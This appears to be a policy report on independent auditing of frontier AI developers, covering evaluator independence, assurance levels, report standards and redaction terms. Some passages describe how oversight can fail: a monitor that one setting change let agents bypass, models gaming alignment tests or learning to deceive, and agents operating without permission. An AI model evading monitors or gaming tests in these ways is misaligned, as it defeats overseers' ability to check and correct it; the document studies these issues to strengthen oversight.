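Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the closest to the traditional one. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although Anthropic says the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

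On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that would rule out such an evaluator. It asks developers to use evaluators that have no other significant commercial business with them and take no reward that depends on what they find. Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Anthropic presents Accenture's experience of deploying AI in businesses and governments as a qualification. It may be one, but a firm that earns money from the spread of AI also has something to lose if it reports that a leading model is unsafe. In October, Anthropic said evaluators need to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess and not depending on it financially.

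METR takes no money from AI companies. It lists foundations, individual donors and the UK AI Security Institute among its funders, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction, but accepts "significant free tokens" from developers (free use of their models) for evaluations, research and engineering. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments.

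Transluce takes no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve Transluce's staff. The two organizations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much access to give it next. That would put Transluce under much the same pressure as a paid auditor whose contract is coming up for renewal.

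Others in the field think evaluators should charge. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in established industries, and it relies on a conflict-of-interest policy to protect its work. Fees would let evaluators hire more people, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field. But charging the company under review brings back the problem that METR and Transluce avoid by refusing payment.

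### Can METR check Anthropic?

When Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, he gave METR as an example and compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not independent, it has too few people, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

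Gyges considers METR's social ties the most serious problem. METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people under audit, or if their managers had such a history with the client's managers. Gyges thinks that under those rules METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic, and proposes that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

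Gyges also criticises METR's finances. METR receives free tokens, the main product AI companies sell, and Gyges puts their value in the millions of dollars. Gyges links METR's funding to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its own main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre from which METR split off. Gyges writes that METR has mostly cut that tie, but that it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where that money would end up, but admits to having no proof.

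Gyges argues that even a perfectly independent METR could not record what Anthropic does, let alone restrain it, because METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Bank supervisors work for a government that can prosecute, and a bank cannot opt out of supervision, whereas METR's staff know that Anthropic can send them home. Anthropic could have given a professional auditor enforceable powers by contract but chose not to. Gyges concludes that the bank comparison is a "malicious lie" meant to sabotage real regulation, and that METR is complicit because it did not correct the comparison.

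METR has a partial answer to the last charge. When it stated earlier that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, it added that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". That is close to Gyges's view, though METR wrote it long before Amodei made his comparison. METR's later conduct also counts in its favour, because it told readers at the top of its November assessment how much of its evidence Anthropic had removed. A captive evaluator would have had reason to play that down. But the evidence stayed out, which supports Gyges's point about power.

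Similar criticism has come from within the AI safety community. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a post by a writer who fears human extinction from superintelligent AI, argues that evaluations have ended up helping the companies. Another defence is that almost everyone qualified to do this work knows people at the companies. One reader replied that expertise is rare, and that critics should object to particular decisions instead of inferring harm from personal connections. The same reader took more seriously the post's point that evaluators may fear losing access to models if they speak out.

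Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. If Anthropic can end the arrangement, METR can be honest only for as long as Anthropic tolerates it, and nothing in METR's funding or conflict policy changes that. Gyges's suspicion about the RAND grant is a guess. METR has too few staff to oversee the whole company, but this matters less for a narrow question, as its one-person test of Anthropic's monitoring showed. The free tokens matter mainly because METR would have to replace them if a company stopped supplying them.

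That same week, evaluators' ties to AI companies and to effective altruism became a political issue in Washington. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for being close to both. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI a grave danger. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and that former company employees are well suited to the work.

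These ties could bias a report in opposite directions. Friendship with a company's staff may make an evaluator too lenient, while a prior belief that AI is very dangerous may make the same evaluator too alarmed. Choosing evaluators from outside the movement would address only the bias toward alarm, and might make leniency worse if they did business with the companies. Curi also reports Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would have strong incentives to look for faults, but also to exaggerate them and to learn each other's secrets.

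### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Koivula and Tlaie propose that a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, rather than the developer, select and pay the evaluators. Leading AI companies would each contribute, for instance, 0.05 per cent of what they invest in general-purpose AI. In 2025 that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

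The Gujarat experiment is the closest test of this idea, but the researchers filled the central fund with money raised for the study. The experiment therefore could not show whether plants would have pressured a fund that needed their contributions. A voluntary AI fund would face that risk, since a large contributor could threaten to leave after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would remove the threat, but it would need a law.

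The Gujarat experiment also supports random assignment, though only as part of a package of changes. The researchers had dozens of audit firms to draw on, and more wanted to take part than they could use. AI has only a handful of evaluators, and they specialise. Random assignment could work where several groups can examine the same subject, but it would make little sense to send a biosecurity group to inspect training records for signs of deception. Developers would also have to give up their say over who audits them.

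Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Evaluators who had to wait before joining a developer would be less likely to soften a report in the hope of a job. A wait before joining an auditor would keep out recent developer employees with loyalties or unsold shares, but it would also exclude some of the people who know the systems best. The Gujarat experiment did not test either rule.

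Gujarat's old system already included accreditation and rotation, and auditors could lose their certificates. Koivula and Tlaie recommend accreditation and rotation for AI, and Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities. The experiment did not compare plants with and without these rules, so the rules may have prevented even worse reporting. But they clearly were not enough while plants chose and paid their auditors and hardly anyone checked the readings. Accreditation is also of little use without a settled standard behind it.

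Brundage and colleagues also call for an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the American accounting board. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The Gujarat experiment offers some support for inspecting auditors' work, though again it tested back-checks only in combination with the other changes. The American board inspects auditors on a much larger scale, but because Congress put the auditors of all public companies under it, it is hard to tell how they would have behaved without it.

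Developers could start back-checks before any such body exists. A second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests, or read the same records without seeing the first team's conclusions. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. OpenAI's four pilots cover different subjects, so readers will have only one group's findings on most questions.

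## What an audit report contains

Readers who have only one group's findings on a question cannot check them against anyone else's. They can judge how far to rely on the findings only if the auditor explains in the report how it reached them.

### The parts of a usable report

A report needs to state which models, systems and risks the auditor examined, when, and what the auditor left out. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to explain each exclusion, since a refusal by the developer means something different from a lack of time. Readers who don't know the scope may mistake a finding about one product for one about the whole company. Dates matter because developers release models often. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a scorecard that grades AI companies, came out in December 2025 with a note that it used evidence only up to 8 November. It therefore missed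 new models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Without the note, readers would have assumed the grades covered those models.

From a description of the auditor's access, readers can tell whether the auditor searched thoroughly and found nothing or had no means of finding anything. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, written by developers and outsiders between 2023 and early 2025, and found that only seven specified what access, computing power or time the evaluators had.

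The auditor also has to name the standard it applied. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "adequate" means adequate under the law, under the company's own policy or in the auditor's opinion. Confirming that a company followed its release procedure is useful, but it isn't evidence that the procedure is good.

Readers need to know the method because small choices can change a result. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses laboratory problems. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI had used an easier format with one right answer per question. When SecureBio, which developed the test, required both models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had named its format but had not explained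 that the format might hide an improvement.

Findings need enough context for readers to interpret them. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its scores on chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. One of the six comparisons favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. The auditor should also explain its reasoning and recommend remedies. Charnock and colleagues propose that each report by embedded evaluators list the earlier recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed.

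A statement of confidence stops readers from making too much of small differences in scores. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On similar questions it might score from 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scored 87 is not necessarily better. Findings about how a company behaves, such as whether staff followed a procedure, rarely come with a margin of error, so the auditor has to express its confidence in them another way.

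Limitations and conflicts of interest affect how far readers can rely on a report's conclusions. Eighteen of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored acknowledged some limitations, but usually in general terms. Readers can act on a specific limitation, such as investigators being unable to query the model they were investigating, but a warning that no test is exhaustive applies to every test. Only three reports disclosed anything about how the organisation chose or paid its evaluators or what conflicts they had, and most of this information concerned the people who supplied human scores for comparison, not the evaluators themselves.

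None of the 20 reports gave the conditions under which its findings would expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion list the model version, safety settings and deployment route it depends on, and the changes that would require a new assessment. A single expiry date would not work for every finding, because one about how the board handles safety might hold for a year, while one about a filter could be outdated within days. There is no agreement yet on how large a change in a model's abilities should invalidate a conclusion. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with a detailed public report at least every quarter, which would limit how out of date a conclusion could become.

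### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Financial auditors make a similar distinction between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. An AAL is not a safety grade, since an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. AALs cover the auditor's methods and independence as well as access, so they are broader than the access levels proposed for the European code.

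| Level | What the auditor has | What it might conclude | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, black-box access to several versions of a model, written statements from the company, some interviews | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
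| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, grey-box access to key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Records of computing use rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, compromised chips |
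| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, tamper-evident records, tests of hardware, surprise inspections | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues rated the best practice at the time as AAL-1. Outside reviews typically covered one system for a few weeks, and the reviewers took most of what the company told them on trust. Such work would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields, but the paper includes it because it provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

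At AAL-2, auditors use the company's documents as a guide but base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 audits could be ready by mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. METR's arrangement at Anthropic now meets some of the conditions, such as extended access to internal systems. But AAL-2 also requires accredited auditors and stricter rules on independence, so deeper access alone is not enough. The paper's very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

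The main obstacle to the top levels is establishing that nobody has withheld anything important. Someone can switch off a safety feature with a small change or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and either act might leave no trace in the records an auditor receives. To rule out hidden training runs, the auditor would have to account for nearly all of a company's computing power, using logs that the company could not secretly alter. These records also contain some of the company's most valuable secrets. The paper's summary describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, though a later passage calls AAL-3 only "very difficult". The paper suggests that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

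MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a later pilot of some of the necessary technology, in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google could not read, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. Both parties approved the code in advance, and the hardware proved that the secure enclave was running it. This can protect both sides' secrets during a test, but an auditor would need other evidence that the company had no undisclosed model running elsewhere.

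### One claim at two levels

If a developer states that "this model is not used internally without monitoring", an auditor would first have to make the claim precise. "This model" might or might not include earlier checkpoints and specialised versions. "Monitoring" could mean that the company keeps a record, that software reads every session, or that a person reviews a few sessions a week later. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators ask whether monitors cover all the agent activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether anyone reviews the flags properly.

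At AAL-1, the auditor would have a written statement from the company, an overview of its safeguards and interviews with key staff. The auditor could send prompts to the model, but the answers would reveal almost nothing about who monitors the model. If the company said it monitors all internal use, the auditor would notice a glaring contradiction, such as a policy that exempted a whole research team. If the auditor found none, it could report the company's claim and write that nothing in the documents or interviews contradicted it. A reader would learn that the company has a policy and that its staff describe it consistently.

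At AAL-2, the auditor could use records of computing use to list where the model had run, then check whether a random sample of sessions appeared in the monitoring records. It could also stage harmful actions to see whether the monitors flagged them, read reports of past incidents, and ask engineers outside the monitoring team how they would run the model without being monitored.

METR found a flaw of this kind when it tested part of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that one monitor covered only activity that Anthropic's systems labelled as coming from Claude Code. Changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitor. An AAL-1 auditor would probably have missed this, because the written policy could have accurately described what Anthropic intended.

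The AAL-2 auditor could then write that it had checked a given number of sessions between two dates, that monitors had covered all but a few, and that it had found one way to bypass them. It could not say the original claim was true without exception, because a system missing from the computing records would never have entered the sample, and at this level the auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving it.

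### Verdicts, grades, reviews and investigations

The auditor in this example could publish anything from a one-word result to a hundred-page report. A pass-or-fail opinion is the easiest kind to use. A government department could require a pass at a stated assurance level before buying an AI service, and an insurer could set the same condition. But the result means little without a settled standard, and it doesn't distinguish a company that passed comfortably from one that barely did.

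A graded scorecard lets readers compare companies and follow them over time. The Future of Life Institute concluded from its 2025 index that even the best performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight, which readers could not have learned from a ranking alone. But the grader decides how much each item counts, so a company can gain marks for publishing a policy that another grader would consider worthless.

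In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR starts from the company's own argument and states where it agrees. This saves time because the company has already assembled the evidence. It also fits the industry's view of outside scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm evaluations or claims about safety (*FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, 2025). However, a reviewer who only checks the developer's argument may miss risks that the developer left out.

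An open investigation starts from a question or an incident, as the one by METR and Redwood Research did after the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators can follow evidence wherever their access allows and report things that nobody had claimed or denied. The report is hard to compare with others, and few people outside the field will read all of it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for investigations of this kind. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", at least for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies' claims about that risk are too vague to confirm or disprove, and together they don't cover the important questions. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on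 an alignment test only because training taught it to game such tests. Cotra therefore wants outside groups to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for many different ways to test them.

Cotra also wants evidence transparency, meaning that investigators publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Companies could then learn from one another in enough detail to copy what works, which they struggle to do in private for social and legal reasons. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than company employees from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. They would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgement on every hard question. Cotra concedes that nobody can achieve perfect evidence transparency.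 In the Hugging Face investigation, METR published an account of its methods but not its code or the prompts it gave the AI agents that helped with the analysis.

Many people who rely on audits need something shorter than a full report. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers lack the time and technical background to read evaluation reports closely, and that auditors use the reports more than policymakers do. Brundage and colleagues want the public summary of each audit to state the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions in a standard form. Investors and officials could then compare companies, which they could not do with a set of unrelated investigations.

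Cotra's argument is convincing for loss of control, where a confident verdict would rest on measurements that nobody yet knows how to make. It applies less well to claims that an auditor can make precise. For example, an auditor can check whether monitors covered a sample of sessions and report the answer in a sentence. If the evidence were published too, experts could test that answer, and everyone else could just read the sentence. Under the proposal from Brundage and colleagues, the public might get only a summary without the evidence, and outside experts could not test the answer.

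### The reporting standards

Four documents now set out what evaluators or developers should disclose. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers how evaluators work as well as what they write. Evaluators must identify themselves and state their scope, the limits on their access and any constraints on publication. They must disclose conflicts of interest, choose their own methods and refuse any payment that depends on the result. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, applies it to every model it assesses. It says publicly when its access was insufficient and whether redactions affect its conclusions. It also goes beyond the standard by publishing corrections and by keeping some test questions entirely private so that it can detect models trained on the rest.

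The details in an audit report can change how a reader interprets a score. In one assessment of an unreleased model, SecureBio identified the checkpoint and reasoning setting it had tested. Two older models still did better on two biology tests after SecureBio corrected for refusals, but it disclosed that the older models had refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions, so those comparisons rest on only part of each test.

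The Canadian list, published by ISED, is voluntary guidance for any evaluator, from a developer to a government agency. ISED asks evaluators to report at least the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainties and limits, and any conflicts of interest. It advises them to withhold dangerous material, techniques that would help attackers, and some test questions, because developers may otherwise train models on those questions. The guidance is part of a series by members of an international network of nine countries and the European Union. The American member has produced a report template, but according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the network has not settled how flexible templates should be. Uniform reports are easier to compare, but a rigid template encourages developers to focus on meeting its requirements.

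Staufer and colleagues designed Audit Cards for evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits. The cards cover six subjects: who the auditors are, what they examined, how they examined it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators can add this information to an existing system card. The scoring measures disclosure, so a report that states that nobody reviewed it, and explains why, earns full marks for review. The main documented use of Audit Cards is scoring those 20 reports.

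*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets 28 criteria for how developers report question-and-answer tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. A developer can withhold a dangerous detail without losing points if it shares the detail with an independent body that vouches for it in the report.

Developers can use STREAM as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade them. Reed and colleagues, who all helped write the standard, applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met, fully or in part, by at least one report. No report met the other seven. None of the companies gave a sample question from these tests, fully described how it had tried to draw out the model's best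 performance, or said what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. But even a perfect score would not show that a model was safe. McCaslin and colleagues' criteria cover only the reporting, so a developer could score well with a badly flawed test as long as it disclosed enough for readers to find the flaws.

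## Who controls what gets published

An evaluator can follow all these reporting standards and still publish very little, because its contract with the developer determines how much of its report the public may read. Some contracts let the developer approve, cut or delay the text. Others exclude certain subjects from the report, or let the developer drop out of the evaluation without the public knowing. A company could reasonably want any of these terms, but it could also misuse them to hide problems.

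### What the terms protect

Under a right of prior approval, the evaluator cannot publish until the developer accepts the text. The developer can correct errors and catch secrets left in by mistake, and it will probably open more of its records if it knows it will see the report before publication. But it can also block a damaging report, and the public may never learn that anyone wrote one. An evaluator who expects this may soften the draft before the developer sees it.

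METR has worked on similar terms. When it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the version that appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR could refuse to put its name to a text it disagreed with, but Anthropic decided what went into the system card. METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 was also reviewed before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the cuts: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato wrote that none of them changed METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a publication METR did not intend as robust formal oversight. That reasoning would not apply to a report that a company presents to the public as its outside check.

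A redaction right lets the developer remove passages but not stop the rest from being published. The developer can use it to protect trade secrets and withhold details that would help attackers. But contracts often let the developer cut any "non-public information", which covers almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company. A developer could leave a criticism in place and remove the evidence for it, so that readers take the criticism for opinion.

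An evaluator who has read the full text can tell readers whether the redactions were fair. METR has done this for Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models commit sabotage. METR (2025) reviewed the first report and found its redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR (2026) judged the redactions in the Claude Opus 4.6 report on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them.

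A delay gives the developer time to fix a fault before attackers read about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors would give developers time to fix findings before publication. OpenAI can also request publication delays in its pilots. If a delay has no fixed end, a developer can keep asking for more time until it has replaced the model and few people still care about the finding. A fix may also take months, for example if the model learned to deceive during training, and people who use the model in the meantime have a reason to know about the fault.

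A ban on discussing unreleased models protects product plans, but it also covers the models outsiders know least about, which staff may already be using with wide permissions. If a developer decides that a model behaves too badly to release, the ban also keeps the evidence of that behaviour from the public. METR's recent work suggests that developers can give auditors access without such a ban, since four companies let METR publish conclusions about their internal models.

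Under some contracts, the evaluator can publish what the developer's staff said only after the developer confirms it in writing, which OpenAI calls attestation. An engineer may misremember something or speculate about another team's work, and the developer can reasonably object to having this published as fact. But the developer can also refuse to confirm something true but embarrassing. The developer also learns from the request what someone said, and may be able to work out who said it if the evaluator spoke to only a few people. Employees who realise this may tell the evaluator less.

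A company is more willing to try an unfamiliar kind of review if it has the right to leave silently, but that right also lets it withdraw if the findings are bad. The published results will then come disproportionately from companies that had less to fear, and readers will not know how many others dropped out.

### Four companies that could leave silently

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating on their own without permission. METR had previously had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval, but the pilot agreements for this one gave the four companies no right to approve the public report.

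METR first collected evidence from each company and wrote a private report for that company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report from what remained. One week before planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments, but it did not ask for their approval.

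Until a company had approved the use of some of its information, it could withdraw secretly for any reason. Because the private reports came before that approval, a company could read METR's assessment of it and then withdraw. All four named companies stayed. If a fifth had joined and left, the terms would have kept readers from learning about it. METR could have prevented secret withdrawals by announcing the participants at the start, though fewer companies might then have agreed to take part.

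The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark the gaps. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This statement does not rule out other redactions.

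METR itself also left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Careful editors often cut such claims, but METR described no matching test for flattering ones. If it applied the test only to unflattering claims, the report would lean in the companies' favour. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report gives readers little help in judging which of the four guarded its agents best.

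METR said it made these choices because it needed good working relationships with the companies. That need also made it slower to contest redactions. It stood by its conclusions, but wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure. One reader of METR's summary commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." None of the four companies had to require this restraint by contract, so better contracts would solve only part of the problem. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful whatever its contract allows.

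### The redacted assessment of Anthropic's research

Six months later, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

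METR exercised this right in the opening lines of the published assessment, where it said that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence for them. Anthropic's reason, which METR quoted, was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A later table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR stated that this table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

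This is a much fuller statement of limits than the one in the Frontier Risk Report. Readers can see which parts of METR's reasoning rest on public evidence and which rest on METR's word. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. For those, readers have only a vague idea of what is missing, and better drafting could not fix this.

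Readers can still infer a good deal. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public version includes data on models that Anthropic had not released. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.) Someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump. The data on unreleased models make that argument difficult, and any reader can check this without trusting METR.

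On other points, readers can see only METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that METR reported no bottleneck that would keep research from accelerating further, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. An outside expert who suspects that a shortage of chips or good experimental ideas will slow research down cannot check whether METR considered this properly.

The redactions are a reason to be less confident in any interpretation of the report, including the view that the hidden evidence is more alarming than the published evidence. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that there is a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make. METR did find the hidden evidence more informative, but informative evidence can also be reassuring or ambiguous, and METR wrote that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

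Two published details suggest that Anthropic did not consistently use its power over publication to hide embarrassing findings. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa compares this with the private version of the same report. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could have cut the comparison as non-public information but did not.

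METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same redaction right, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company that wanted only to protect its image would have had reason to remove this disagreement.

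Anthropic's stated reason is also harder to judge than an ordinary claim of commercial secrecy, because the same redaction can serve two purposes. It can protect research methods that are worth money to Anthropic, and it can keep those methods from competitors, which people who fear a race to build ever more powerful AI would also want. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material. Legislators could then read the evidence, and Anthropic's competitors would not get it as long as the legislators kept it confidential.

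In October, Anthropic announced the terms of its continuing arrangement with METR. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. On paper, the October terms are better than those of the Frontier Risk Report because readers know that a report will appear. But the assessment published three weeks later had most of its best evidence removed, and few readers would call that narrow. METR began that assessment in August, two months before the announcement, so it may not be a fair test of the new terms. If METR's next report has gaps of the same size, Anthropic will have to explain what it means by "narrow".

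In September, Cotra wrote that a careful reader could interpret METR's report on the Hugging Face attack about as well as Cotra could. No outsider could say the same of the November assessment. METR published the two about ten weeks apart, and both concerned sensitive systems inside a frontier developer. But the report covered a past incident, while the assessment covered how Anthropic improves its models, which is what its competitors most want to know. The public is likely to see less of the evidence the more closely a question concerns the source of a company's lead.

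### OpenAI's publication terms

OpenAI's pilots have not yet produced reports, so only the announced terms can be compared with METR's experience.

| Arrangement | What the developer can hold back | What the evaluator may tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and four companies, May 2026 | Any non-public information about itself, and its whole participation until it has approved some | Redactions that METR considers highly relevant to its conclusions |
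| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and statements by staff that OpenAI has not confirmed | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

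Apollo Research plans two reports, one on what OpenAI's training rewards and one on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI would detect subversion. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. METR did not report having such a limit at Anthropic. The limit is less effective in the common case where a fact is both confidential and unfavourable, because OpenAI can truthfully cite confidentiality. OpenAI may also redact the evidence behind a conclusion, so Apollo could end up in the same position as METR in November.

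Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee if OpenAI confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives Apollo a reason to treat conversations as leads and look for documents that show the same thing. When there are no documents, Apollo may be able to tell readers only that OpenAI would not confirm something about, for example, its monitoring. Readers would then have reason to be suspicious of the monitoring without knowing what the employee had said.

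Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and can request redactions. Transluce will also have access to at least one internal-only model, but it cannot publish any results about that model. If OpenAI's tests for deception worked well on released models and failed on the internal one, Transluce could publish only the good results. It is allowed to say that OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, and in such a case that might be the most important information in the report.

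The full version, including what the public cannot read, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. Managers will therefore find it harder to ignore a serious finding, and they cannot tell the board that the evaluators found nothing. However, the committee oversees the company from within the same organisation, and the terms Transluce describes do not require it to act on what it reads or to respond publicly.

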